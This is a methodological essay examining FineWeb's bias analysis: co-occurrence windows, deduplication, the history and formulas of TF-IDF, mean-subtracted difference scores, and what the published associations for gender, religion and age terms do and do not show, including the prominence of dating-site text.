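The sentence and the ten-word window are both narrow, but they give different results for two of the five words. "Loaves" is in a different sentence from "woman" but is right next to it once "the" is removed. "Oven" is in the same sentence but 13 places away, even without the stop words. The number of other words paired with "woman" on this page also varies widely. It is 599 for the whole document, 100 for the 100-word window, 27 for the sentence, and at most 18 for the ten-word window.

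Counting co-occurrence across a whole document links many unrelated words. Suppose a page about a woman and her bakery mentions an old oven and also carries the headline "Man held after robbery". The count links "robbery" to "woman" and "bakery" to "man", and it links every word on the page to "old", even though "old" describes only the oven. A page with terms for two subgroups contributes the same words to both, which makes the groups look more alike. This may be one reason why FineWeb's scores for "man" and "woman" are so close. "Police", for example, scores 0.014 for "man" and 0.012 for "woman".

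But there is a good case for the wide window. The loan is hers, and a sentence window misses that connection because the writer is calling her "she" by then. Lists that include pronouns, like those for the Pile and Dolma, recover some of these cases, but only for gender. Models also learn from more than one sentence at a time. Penedo and colleagues trained their test models on FineWeb in sequences of 2,048 tokens, more than three times the length of an average document.

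The choice of window may matter less in practice than the bakery example suggests, at least for some questions. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis with windows of 20, 200 and 500 words and with whole documents, and got consistent results, with some variation for whole documents, which in their corpus included entire books. But they measured each group's share of all the race or gender terms near a disease. In the 100-word window, words for Black people made up 46% of the race terms and words for white people 38%. Such shares depend heavily on how common the terms are overall, which doesn't change with the window. A ranked list of context words for each group could vary much more from one window to another.

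### Long pages, templates and duplicates

Whole-document counting gives long pages extra weight because they are more likely to contain any given subgroup term and they bring in more context words. If the analyst counts every pair of occurrences, the number of pairs grows with the square of the page's length. A page with five uses of "woman" and five of "dating" produces 25 pairs, and a page twice as long with ten of each produces 100. Counting each word at most once per document prevents this squared growth, but long pages still get extra weight because they contain more distinct words.

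Templates are harder to deal with. A dating site may have a page for every town, identical except for the town's name and a few profiles. These pages count as thousands of documents that all link the same words to the same group.

FineWeb's deduplication catches many such pages but not all. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 112 short numerical fingerprints from them, arranged in 14 sets of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints in any one set match. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, where *s* is the similarity of their five-word sequences, from 0 to 1. It is 98.8% at a similarity of 0.85, 77% at 0.75, and about 5% at 0.5. FineWeb's deduplication also chains matches together, so if A matches B and B matches C, only one of the three remains. This catches more pages from large templates, but many that have a lot of their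 own text will still get through.

In the filter audit, C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central America, compared with 64.7% for Northern America. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as the over-flagging of a marginalised region. But a rate so close to 100% could also mean that many of the sentences came from near-identical adult pages built from templates.

FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl snapshot, so a page that Common Crawl visited in 30 snapshots can appear 30 times. Penedo and colleagues chose this approach because removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots gave poor results. It left 4 trillion tokens, compared with 20 trillion when they deduplicated each snapshot separately, but models trained on the smaller set were hardly better than models trained without any deduplication. In the oldest snapshots, it removed up to 90% of the text.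 In the one they examined, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords.

In another experiment, the team kept only one document per web address, which removed 71.5% of the 20 trillion tokens. Without this deduplication, a co-occurrence count gives more weight to pages that stay online for years and are crawled repeatedly than to pages that soon vanish. If dating portals last longer than personal blogs, their vocabulary counts for more, regardless of how many people write that way.

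The 10-billion-token sample will contain few duplicates. Penedo and colleagues consider an extreme case in which 100 snapshots are exact copies of each other. Even then, a sample of 1 billion tokens would contain almost no repeated documents. At 10 billion, by the same arithmetic, only about one document in 20 would have a duplicate in the sample. Heavily duplicated pages still carry extra weight, because a page with 90 copies in the corpus is 90 times as likely to enter the sample as a page with one. Removing duplicates from the sample would barely change the result.

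Whether to correct for repeated copies of a page depends on the question. A count meant to describe the training data of a model should include every copy, since a model trained on FineWeb is trained on all of them. If the goal is to describe how people write about a group, each page should count once. FineWeb stores the web address of every document, so researchers can do either, and can also limit how many documents a single site contributes.

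## Scoring context words with TF-IDF

After extracting the documents that contain a subgroup term, the analyst scores each context word in them. A plain count isn't much use, because the words with the highest counts are common everywhere. "People" and "time" would appear more often than "synagogue" in almost any large set of web pages, probably even in the pages that contain "jewish".

TF-IDF is meant to correct for this by multiplying two quantities. Term frequency (TF) is the number of times a word occurs in a document. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is a weight that rises as the word's document frequency falls. Document frequency is the number of documents in the collection that contain the word at least once.

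### A weight made for searching

IDF comes from document retrieval, the task of finding the documents in a collection that answer a request. A simple system ranks documents by how many of the request's terms they contain, so matches on common and rare terms count equally. *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972) proposed giving rare terms more weight.

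Spärck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, redefined a term's specificity in terms of its use, measured by the number of documents to which it applies. Indexers had usually judged specificity by meaning, so they considered "cocoa" more specific than "beverage" because it names something more precise. But in a collection where most documents are about cocoa, the word "cocoa" is little help in telling them apart.

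One of her three test collections had 200 documents, and 144 of them contained the word stem "flow". She first tried deleting such frequent terms from the requests, but people relied on them, and in one collection the share of relevant documents that searches could find fell from 75% to 25%. So she kept the frequent terms and gave them less weight. Her weights were whole numbers that fell by one each time the number of documents containing a term roughly doubled. In the collection of 200, a term found in 90 documents had a weight of 2, and a term found in three had a weight of 7. The weighting substantially improved the results in all three collections.

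The idea grew out of her earlier work with co-occurrence. As she recalled in *IDF term weighting and IR research lessons* (2004), she had been grouping terms that occurred in the same documents, so that a search for one could also match the others. The groups helped less than she had hoped because terms found in many documents dominated them. Common words also dominate counts of the words around "jewish".

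Spärck Jones worked with lists that recorded only whether a term was present, so her weight ignored how often a document repeated it. Gerard Salton's group at Cornell had been working on term frequency, and Salton and Yang combined it with her weight in 1973. TF-IDF later spread to web search engines and then to tasks such as summarising text.

Penedo and colleagues describe TF-IDF as a measure of specificity and use it to measure how specific words are to the subgroup terms. This differs from the original sense of specificity, in which a word has only one value in a given collection. For example, the IDF of "dating" is the same on a page that contains "jewish" as on a page that contains "hindu". Any difference between the groups must come from term frequency or from a later step.

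### The formula and a common variant

In its plain form, the weight is

idf = log(*n* / df)

where *n* is the number of documents in the collection and df is the word's document frequency. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero, and each halving of the document frequency adds the same amount.

Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, gives a reason for the logarithm. The fraction df / *n* is the probability that a randomly chosen document contains the word. If words occurred independently, the probability of finding several of them in one document would be the product of their separate probabilities. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, which suits a search engine that adds up the weights of matching words. Robertson grants that words aren't independent.

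Software often uses a variant. The documentation for scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, part of a popular Python library for machine learning, gives this default:

idf = ln((1 + *n*) / (1 + df)) + 1

The ones inside the fraction act like one extra document that contains every word once, which prevents division by zero. The 1 at the end gives a word found in every document a weight of 1 instead of 0. It also narrows the relative gap between the weights of common and rare words.

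By default, the library then scales each document to unit length. It divides every score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores, so the squares of the new scores add up to 1. Suppose a page contains only three different words, with scores of 4.86, 3.98 and 1.91. The square root of the sum of their squares is 6.57, so the scaled scores are 0.74, 0.61 and 0.29.

Scaling stops long pages from getting high scores just because they repeat words more often, but it gives higher scores to words on short pages. If a page uses 100 different words once each and all have the same IDF, each word scores 0.10. On a page with 400 such words, each scores 0.05. One use of "dating" in a short personal ad therefore counts for more than one use in a long magazine article.

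### A corpus of 1,000 documents

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, with "jewish" in 20 of them, "dating" in 50, "said" in 400 and "synagogue" in two. Of the 20 documents with "jewish", eight contain "dating", eight contain "said" and two contain "synagogue". To keep the arithmetic simple, no document uses any of these words more than once, and there is no length scaling. The last column gives each word's average score over the 20 documents, calculated with scikit-learn's formula.

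| Context word | Documents in the corpus | IDF | Documents with "jewish" | Number expected by chance | Average TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dating | 50 | 3.98 | 8 | 1 | 1.59 |
| said | 400 | 1.91 | 8 | 8 | 0.77 |
| synagogue | 2 | 6.81 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

"Dating" is in 5% of all documents, so if it had nothing to do with "jewish", we would expect it in one of the 20 documents containing "jewish", but it is in eight. "Said" is also in eight of the 20, but we would expect that because it is in 40% of all documents, so it is no more common near "jewish" than anywhere else.

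"Dating" comes first, as it should, but "said" still has about half its score. "Said" also scores higher than "synagogue", which never occurs without "jewish" in this corpus. With the plain formula, "said" would drop to 0.37 and "synagogue" to 0.62, so the order of these two depends on the 1 that scikit-learn adds. TF-IDF reduces the weight of common words, but a common word with no association can still get a high score because TF-IDF doesn't compare the number of documents in which two words occur together with the number expected by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) and significance tests do make that comparison.

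Repetition can make the problem worse. News articles tend to use "said" several times, and if each of the eight documents used it three times, its average score would be 2.30, well above that of "dating". Some later search formulas, such as BM25, limit this effect by adding less to the score for each further occurrence of a word.

### The comparison that IDF left behind

Robertson's explanation of why IDF works so well in search also shows what goes missing when it is used to measure bias. In 1976, he and Spärck Jones derived a weight for search terms from two probabilities. One, *p*, is the probability that a relevant document contains the term, and the other, *q*, is the probability that a non-relevant one does. The weight is

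log(*p*(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *p*)*q*))

A term's relevance weight is zero if the term is equally common in relevant and non-relevant documents. Before a search, the system has no information about which documents are relevant. Robertson shows that with some simplifying assumptions, such as treating nearly the whole collection as non-relevant, the formula reduces to something very close to IDF. In this account, IDF is the part of the comparison that a search engine can calculate without that information.

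Somebody studying bias is in a better position because they know exactly which documents contain "jewish". If we treat those 20 documents as the relevant ones, *p* is 0.4 for both "dating" and "said". For "dating", *q* is 42 out of 980, or about 0.043, and the weight is 2.70. For "said", *q* is 392 out of 980, which is also 0.4, so the weight is zero.

Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque (2025), in *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme*, connect TF-IDF to a significance test for whether a word is more concentrated in one document than chance would explain. The connection holds only under idealised conditions, such as all documents having the same length and the word appearing equally often in every document that contains it. Web pages meet neither condition. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) derives similar scores from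 a test for burstiness, the tendency of some words to be absent from most documents and frequent in a few.

These two results help explain why TF-IDF is good at finding what a page is about. But they only concern how a single word is spread over documents. "Dating" would get a high score on a page that repeated it twenty times, whether or not the page also contained "jewish".

### What FineWeb documents and what the numbers imply

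Penedo and colleagues name TF-IDF as their measure but do not give its formula, say which documents they computed IDF over, or explain how they turned the scores from many pages into one score for each subgroup term. Their list of linked resources doesn't include code for the bias analysis. However, Hugging Face hosts a repository called *FineWebBiasAnalyses*, by the user meg, which contains a notebook and a list of required software. The change note for that list includes "tfidfvectorizer", scikit-learn's tool for turning raw documents into TF-IDF scores. The analysis therefore very likely used scikit-learn, but the note doesn't show which settings. The notebook is the place to start for anyone who wants to reproduce the scores exactly.

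The analysis almost certainly scaled its TF-IDF scores for length, because the published scores are too low otherwise. Every page extracted for "man" contains that word at least once, and scikit-learn's IDF is never below 1, so without length scaling the average score of "man" on those pages would be at least 1. The published average is 0.046, and the other subgroup terms also score far below 1 on their own pages.

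It also seems to have scored each page separately and then averaged the scores. If it had merged all the pages containing "man" into one document before scaling, the squares of all the scores for "man" would add up to 1. The squares of the scores listed in the gender tables add up to less than 0.01. To make up the rest, more than 450 other words would each have to score as highly as "man" itself, which is hard to believe.

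It is less clear which documents the IDF comes from. It could be the whole sample of 10 billion tokens, the pages for all the terms in a category, or only the pages for one term. This choice strongly affects the scores. In the invented corpus, "dating" and "said" each appear in eight of the 20 "jewish" documents, so if we computed IDF from those documents alone, both words would have a weight of 1.85. The score would then not reflect how common either word is elsewhere.

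Judging by the published scores, Penedo and colleagues do not appear to have computed a separate IDF for each term. If they had, every subgroup term would have the minimum IDF weight of 1 on its own pages, since it occurs in all of them. With an IDF from a broader set of documents, rarer terms would tend to score higher. "Christian", by far the most common of the six religion terms, has the lowest score on its own pages, at 0.077, while "buddhist" has the highest, at 0.169. This isn't proof, because pages that repeat "buddhist" many times could also produce the pattern. The most natural candidate for the broader set is the whole sample, because the first of the five steps builds the vocabulary from the whole dataset.

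Other studies have used larger units than the page. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) measured bias in text that language models generated about South Asian identities. It grouped the text by identity and type of writing, so that all the stories about a single Muslim woman with no children, for example, counted as one document. IDF then depends on how many of these documents contain a word, so words that the models use for everyone get little weight. The study also left out words that appeared in the prompts, whereas FineWeb's tables include the target word itself and list "man" as the word most associated with "man".

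*Gender Inequality in English Textbooks Around the World* (2025) used a corpus of only two documents, one female and one male. With the plain formula, a word that occurs in both documents gets a weight of log(2/2), which is zero, so a single mention in the male document would remove a word from the female list. With scikit-learn's formula, the word would keep a weight of 1, compared with 1.41 for a word found in only one document.

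Merging pages by group would not work well for FineWeb. Across millions of pages, almost every ordinary word appears at least once alongside each of the more common religion terms. Most words would have nearly the same IDF, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on term frequency.

### Subtracting the average

FineWeb's fourth step provides part of the missing comparison by subtracting a word's mean score across the terms from its score for each term. Suppose "hindu" also occurs in 20 of the 1,000 invented documents, and eight of those contain "said". The average score of "said" is then 0.77 for both terms, so subtracting the mean leaves zero, and "said" no longer looks associated with either. If only two of the "hindu" documents contain "dating", that word scores 1.59 for "jewish" and 0.40 for "hindu". The mean is 0.99, which leaves difference scores of 0.60 and −0.60.

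After the subtraction, and ignoring length scaling, IDF only multiplies the gap between the groups and cannot change its direction. A gap of ten percentage points in the share of documents counts about twice as much for "dating" as for "said", because the IDF of "dating" is about twice as high.

Penedo and colleagues describe this step differently. They write that they subtract the average TF-IDF "of all other words they co-occur with", and their table captions refer to a mean over all words. If so, they would subtract the same number from every context word's score for "man", apart from tiny differences from leaving out the word itself. But the published difference scores imply that they subtracted 0.024 for the context word "man", 0.018 for "said" and 0.011 for "god".

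The numbers fit a mean taken across the comparison set instead, meaning all the terms in one category. The row for "god" shows this.

| "god" | man | woman | non-binary | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Difference score | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.008 | 0 |

The same calculation works for the six religion terms. "Church" scores 0.027 for "atheist", 0.016 for "christian", 0.005 for "jewish" and "buddhist", 0.004 for "muslim" and 0.003 for "hindu". The mean is 0.010, and subtracting it gives exactly the published difference scores, from 0.017 for "atheist" to −0.007 for "hindu". In some other rows the result differs from the published score by 0.001, as one would expect if the published scores were rounded only after the subtraction.

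This reading also explains the last step, which keeps words with a TF-IDF greater than zero. Every word on the pages has a positive TF-IDF, so taken literally the rule would keep them all. It must therefore refer to the difference score.

### How the other terms change a score

The scores for "non-binary" keep "sex" off the list for "woman", but they also put other words on it. "Said" scores 0.022 for both "man" and "woman", so it doesn't distinguish them. Its score for "non-binary" is only 0.011, which lowers the mean to about 0.018. This gives "said" a difference score of 0.004 for both "man" and "woman", and Penedo and colleagues list it among the words associated with each, although the difference comes from its low score for "non-binary". Perhaps fewer of the pages that use this term are news reports or stories, which often quote people.

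We can recalculate the scores for "man" as if the category had contained only "man" and "woman".

| Context word | TF-IDF for "man" | TF-IDF for "woman" | TF-IDF for "non-binary" | Difference score for "man", three terms | Difference score for "man", two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| god | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| police | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| said | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
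| life | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.001 | −0.001 |

"Life", "day" and "years" are on the published list for "man" even though they score higher for "woman". Of the eleven words on that list besides "man" itself, only "god", "police", "good" and "did" would score above zero in a comparison with "woman" alone, at least to the precision of the published figures. Most of the list therefore does not describe how text about men differs from text about women.

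The mean also gives each term equal weight, however many pages it has. "Non-binary" is much rarer than "man", but it makes up a third of the average. If the mean were weighted by the number of pages, it would be close to the score for "man", and few words would stand out for "man". Neither choice is clearly right, because equal weighting keeps the largest group from becoming the norm for everyone else but lets a small, unusual set of pages affect all the other results. In the religion category, for example, "atheist" has a very low score for "dating", which lowers the mean that the other five terms are compared with.

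The difference scores in each row add up to zero, so no word can be associated with every group in a category. If eight of the 20 "hindu" documents in the invented corpus had contained "dating", its difference score would have been zero for both religions, although it would have been eight times as common as expected near each. An insult that writers direct at all religious people equally would also score zero. To detect it, we would have to compare the pages with the rest of the corpus or add a term from outside the category.

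The number of terms in a category also affects the size of the scores. Each term is included in the average it is compared with, so its difference score is smaller than the gap between its score and the average for the other terms. The difference score is half the gap with two terms, two thirds with three, and five sixths with six. If a word scores 0.006 higher for one term than the average for the others, its difference score would be 0.003 in the age category (two terms), 0.004 in the gender category (three terms) and 0.005 in the religion category (six terms). The higher religion score would not mean that religion terms have stronger associations than age terms.

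### No error bars and no scale

Penedo and colleagues report no significance test or confidence interval for any of the scores. This matters because many of the differences are very small. Half of the twelve words on the list for "man" have a difference score of 0.001, the smallest positive value at three decimal places.

As with raw counts, chance matters most for rare terms. Suppose a word's score varies from page to page with a standard deviation of 0.03. Over a million independent pages, the standard error of the average would be 0.00003, so a difference of 0.001 would be far too large to be due to chance. Over 800 pages, the standard error would be about 0.001, as large as the difference. Because the mean includes every term, a third of any error in the score for "non-binary" carries over into the difference scores for "man" and "woman".

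An analyst could estimate this uncertainty by randomly drawing pages from the sample with replacement and repeating the whole calculation a few hundred times. Drawing whole websites would be better, since pages from one site are not independent.

Even a precise score has no threshold above which an association is strong. Penedo and colleagues say the biases they found for gender, religion and age "are not strong", and the *FineWeb Datasheet* calls the disproportionate associations "relatively low", but neither gives a cutoff. TF-IDF scores also have no natural unit for judging how large they are. Length scaling makes nearly all of them small, so 0.007 looks negligible next to the possible maximum of 1, though a word could reach 1 only if every page contained nothing else.

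The subgroup term's own score gives a better sense of scale. "Man" has a difference score of 0.022 for pages selected because they contain "man", about three times the 0.007 for "god". The score for "god" therefore doesn't seem negligible, but we can't tell from it how many more of the pages contain "god", or whether they are sermons or just use "oh my god".

Scores from different corpora are hard to compare for a similar reason. If "dating" were in five of the 1,000 invented documents rather than 50, its IDF would rise from 3.98 to 6.12. The word would then score higher on a page that contained it once, even if the page's text stayed the same. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally fewer pages about dating than FineWeb, so the word could score differently on the same page in the two corpora if IDF were computed separately for each.

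## What the scores showed in FineWeb

The strongest skew in FineWeb links religion terms to online dating. The differences between "man" and "woman" and between "young" and "old" are much smaller. Penedo and colleagues published word lists with scores but didn't describe the pages the words came from, so most explanations of why a word scores highly, including several below, are conjecture.

### Man, woman and non-binary

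Penedo and colleagues pick out "god", "police", "said" and "good" for "man", and "said", "women", "police", "life", "love", "dating" and "family" for "woman". Some words appear on both lists because their scores for "non-binary" are low, so comparing "woman" directly with "man" gives different results.

| Context word | TF-IDF for "woman" | TF-IDF for "man" | "Woman" minus "man" | Published difference score for "woman" |
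|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| dating | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| sex | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 | −0.001 |
| sexual | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| life | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| said | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| police | 0.012 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.003 |
| god | 0.012 | 0.018 | −0.006 | 0.001 |

"Police" is on the list for "woman" although it scores higher for "man". The largest gap is for "women", but it is mostly uninformative because "women" is the plural of "woman". That leaves "dating", "sex" and "sexual" for "woman" and "god" for "man". "Dating" and "sex" each score about two thirds higher for "woman". These gaps may come from sites that advertise women to men, but the association still wouldn't be harmless, because such advertisements are a fairly direct example of treating women as sexual objects.

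Part of the gap for "god" probably comes from older religious writing, which uses "man" to mean humanity. A page that quotes the King James Bible links "god" to "man" without describing men.

The scores for "woman" and "man" are much closer to each other than to those for "non-binary". "Gender" scores 0.068 for "non-binary", 0.003 for "woman" and 0.001 for "man", as we would expect if many of the pages that mention "non-binary" discuss gender identity. More surprisingly, "women" scores higher for "non-binary" (0.044) than for "woman" (0.031). "People" also scores 0.044 for "non-binary", and "community" scores 0.020, compared with 0.004 for both "woman" and "man". Phrases like "women and non-binary people" in event notices and diversity statements would produce this pattern.

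### Religion and dating

The scores for "dating" are far higher than any in the gender tables. Leaving out "atheist" raises the mean from 0.143 to 0.169, and the last column below shows the difference scores recalculated without it.

| Subgroup term | TF-IDF of the term itself | TF-IDF of "dating" | Published difference score | Without "atheist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jewish | 0.128 | 0.212 | 0.069 | 0.043 |
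| christian | 0.077 | 0.192 | 0.049 | 0.023 |
| muslim | 0.115 | 0.164 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| hindu | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.004 | −0.023 |
| buddhist | 0.169 | 0.133 | −0.009 | −0.036 |
| atheist | 0.095 | 0.009 | −0.134 | – |

In the published scores, "muslim" is skewed towards "dating". When "atheist" is left out of the average, "muslim" is skewed slightly away from "dating", even though the pages containing "muslim" are unchanged. Only "jewish" and "christian" stay above the average. But the raw scores show that "dating" is prominent near all five religions, including "buddhist", whose difference score is negative in both columns.

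For four of the five religions, "dating" scores higher than the religion term itself, which by definition is on every page. The published scores appear to be averages over pages. If so, the average of 0.212 for "dating" means that at least 21% of the pages with "jewish" contain it, since no word can score above 1 on a page. If "dating" scored 0.5 on each page that contains it, which would already be very high, the share would be 42%. Such large shares are hard to believe for a random sample of the web, even with a lot of spam. Counting the pages that contain both words would show whether the shares are real or whether something in the calculation inflated the scores.

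"Atheist" is low because its pages seem to be a different kind of text. Its top words include "god" (0.080), "religion" (0.043) and "think" (0.021), which suggests arguments about belief. "God" scores three times as high for "atheist" as for "christian" (0.026), which hides an otherwise obvious association between "god" and "christian". The published difference score of "god" for "christian" is only 0.003, but it rises to 0.014 without "atheist".

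### Attitudes or advertisements

Penedo and colleagues describe the pattern as a skew towards "online intimacy". The skew could reflect how people write about believers, or just a large number of pages from dating sites. Some of the other words in the religion tables help tell these explanations apart.

| Context word | jewish | christian | muslim | hindu | buddhist | atheist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
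| singles | 0.110 | 0.076 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.002 |
| sites | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| love | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| women | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| men | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| sex | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| girl | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
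| essay | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The scores for "love" near the five religions and "atheist" all lie between 0.013 and 0.017, while "dating" scores more than 20 times as high for "jewish" as for "atheist". If writers in general tied religious people to romance, "love" should also be much more common near the religions than near "atheist". The words that rise with "dating" are typical of advertisements, such as "singles", "personals", "site", "chat" and "free". Both patterns favour the dating-site explanation.

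FineWeb may contain two kinds of dating page. "Sites" scores highest for "christian", "jewish" and "muslim", possibly because some articles rank the best dating sites for each faith. "Single" scores highest for "buddhist" (0.055) and "hindu" (0.054), and "personals" scores highest for "buddhist" and "jewish". These two words may come from template listings on a few large sites.

The same explanation also weakens Penedo and colleagues' finding that "muslim", "jewish", "hindu" and "buddhist" are slightly skewed towards "women". All four are also above the average for "men", as we would expect on dating pages. If we exclude "atheist" from the average for "women", "buddhist" falls just below it and "muslim" is only 0.001 above it.

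Dating pages don't explain all of these associations, because "sex" and "girl" both score highest for "muslim", while "dating" scores higher for "jewish" and "christian". Penedo and colleagues report that "sex" is skewed towards "muslim", "christian" and "jewish". When "atheist" is excluded, only "muslim" is still above the average for "sex", by 0.005, and it is above the average for "girl" by about the same amount. Some of the pages behind these scores may be pornography that the list of blocked adult sites missed. Others may be news about girls' schooling or discussions of relations between the sexes. The scores may also reflect a sexualised stereotype of Muslim women, which is one of the more troubling possibilities in the analysis and one that Penedo and colleagues don't single out.

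"Essay" scores highest for "hindu" (0.017) and "buddhist" (0.013). The word most likely comes from student work on world religions, or from companies that sell such essays and publish samples. If so, its score reflects what teachers set as homework. It would also be another sign, like "dating", that one commercial genre can supply a noticeable part of the text that contains a group's name.

*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label individual lines of FineWeb and found that various kinds of low-quality lines remain after filtering. But its results don't show how many of the pages with "jewish" are advertisements. Finding out would require reading a few hundred of those pages, or sorting them by web address, removing the dating sites and recalculating the scores. If removing a few dozen sites made the scores for "dating" fall sharply, general attitudes to Jews or Christians would be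 a poor explanation for the original scores.

Even if dating sites explain the skew, their pages are still in the training data, and a model trained on FineWeb learns from every advertisement for "Jewish singles", whatever the publisher's motive. The explanation therefore changes what we can infer about people who write on the web more than what we can infer about the corpus.

### Young and old

The words most skewed towards "young" are mostly about people.

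| Context word | TF-IDF for "young" | TF-IDF for "old" |
|---|---|---|
| children | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| women | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| school | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| people | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| family | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| man | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Penedo and colleagues expected "children" and "school". They read the skew towards "women" as consistent with a tendency in English-speaking societies to infantilise women and overemphasise their youth.

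One problem with this reading is that "old" often describes things rather than people. Besides "just", "new" and "like", the words most skewed towards "old" include the contraction fragments "ve" and "don", which suggest informal posts, perhaps about old cars or old phones. The list has no words typical of writing about old age, such as "retired" or "care". If pages containing "old" are less often about people, "women" would score lower on them even if writers treated the ages of men and women identically.

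Comparing "women" with "man" only partly deals with this. "Women" scores nearly twice as high for "young" as for "old", while "man" scores only a quarter higher, so some of the skew towards "young" seems specific to women. But one word is plural and the other singular, and phrases like "old man" are common. We can also reverse the comparison, because "young" is a context word in the gender tables, where it scores 0.009 for "woman" and 0.008 for "man". If text about women emphasised youth heavily, we would expect a bigger gap.

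Evidence from outside FineWeb supports the reading more strongly. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) used nine language models trained on internet text to place 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", on two scales, one from female to male and the other from young to old. In GPT-2 Large, the scales had a correlation of 0.87, so categories that were more male also tended to be older. The other eight models showed similar patterns. US census data since 2009 show no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce, and American women live longer than men. Measured against these real-world data, the association between women and youth is a distortion.

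A correlation as high as 0.87 may mean that the two scales partly measure the same thing in the model, although Guilbeault and colleagues got similar results when they extracted the scales in other ways. They also found that women were portrayed as younger than men across more than a million online images. So Penedo and colleagues are probably right about the web, but their own scores are weak evidence for their claim.

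Words that can only describe people would make a better test. Görge and colleagues list 83 words for young people, including "teenager", "toddlers" and "schoolchildren", and have a separate list for middle age with words like "fortysomething". Some of their words are ambiguous too ("minor", "middle"), but few would describe objects, as "old" does in "old car". Scores for "women" and "men" near words from a list like this, and from a matching list for older people, would be much easier to interpret.

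### What the educational filter changed

Penedo and colleagues repeated the gender analysis on FineWeb-Edu and described the results without giving scores. "Man" is associated with "god" and slightly with "war", "great" and "king". "Woman" is associated with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family". The researchers consider these associations less tied to intimacy than those in FineWeb and closer to what one would expect from material on history and health.

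The change in topics from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu fits this well. The *FineWeb Datasheet* compares topics' shares of pages in samples from the two corpora. In FineWeb-Edu, a cluster labelled as dating, relationships and places is 0.5 percentage points smaller, and one on crime, law and police is 1.2 points smaller. Clusters on royalty and philosophy, on war, and on religion and culture are each about one point larger, and one on medicine and biology is 1.8 points larger. These changes would bring in words like "king", "war", "god" and "cancer" and remove words like "dating" and "police".

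*Organize the Web* (2025) used a different set of topics to estimate the mix that FineWeb-Edu's filter implies for a web corpus, and found larger shifts.

| Topic | Share of the corpus | Share under FineWeb-Edu's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Whether the filter reduced bias depends on which associations count as bias. FineWeb-Edu is probably an improvement if the concern is that a corpus presents women as sexual partners. But it presents women as mothers and patients and men as kings and warriors, which are also stereotypes. Judging by the published words, the filter seems to have replaced some associations with others. It also left some in place, since "family" is on the list for "woman" in both corpora and "god" is on the list for "man" in both.

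Some of the new associations are hard to object to, since accurate history and health pages would link "king" with "man" and "pregnant" with "woman". Men get cancer at least as often as women, so its link with "woman" needs another explanation. It may come partly from the use of the singular, if pages on breast and cervical cancer say "woman" where pages on prostate cancer say "men" or "patients". The links with "children" and "family" are harder to explain. Men have both, but neither word is among those Penedo and colleagues name for "man".

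The published results include no FineWeb-Edu associations for religion or age. This is an important gap because religion terms had the strongest links to intimacy in FineWeb. The drop in spam and advertisements suggests that most of the dating pages are gone from FineWeb-Edu, but the results don't show it.

*The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) introduced a dataset that would make the FineWeb-Edu explanations relatively easy to check. The dataset divides 14.9 million FineWeb-Edu documents into 95 million chunks, averaging about 107 tokens each, and labels every chunk with its main content, tone, key entities and purpose. An analyst could see what the chunks containing both "woman" and "cancer" are about, and how often the two words appear in the same document but never in the same chunk. The dataset wouldn't help with the dating pages in the main corpus.

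### Whether the biases are "not strong"

Penedo and colleagues set no threshold, but the gender and age biases can reasonably be called "not strong". Apart from "women", no word in the comparison of "man" and "woman" above differs by more than 0.006, and several of the published associations disappear when we compare the two terms directly. Every difference score for "old" is 0.002 or less, except that of "old" itself. The published lists also contain no insults and hardly any words that describe character. For example, nothing on the list for "muslim" refers to violence or terrorism.

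But the lists would be unlikely to show such words. In the lists for "man", "non-binary" and all six religion terms, every word has a TF-IDF of at least 0.010 for that term, which suggests that Penedo and colleagues dropped words below that level. Suppose "terrorism" scored 0.009 for "muslim" and 0.001 for each of the other religion terms. Its difference score would be about 0.007, as high as that of "sex", but the cutoff would keep it off the list. Rare words are even less likely to appear. A slur that scored 0.10 on one page in 500 would average 0.0002, which rounds to zero.

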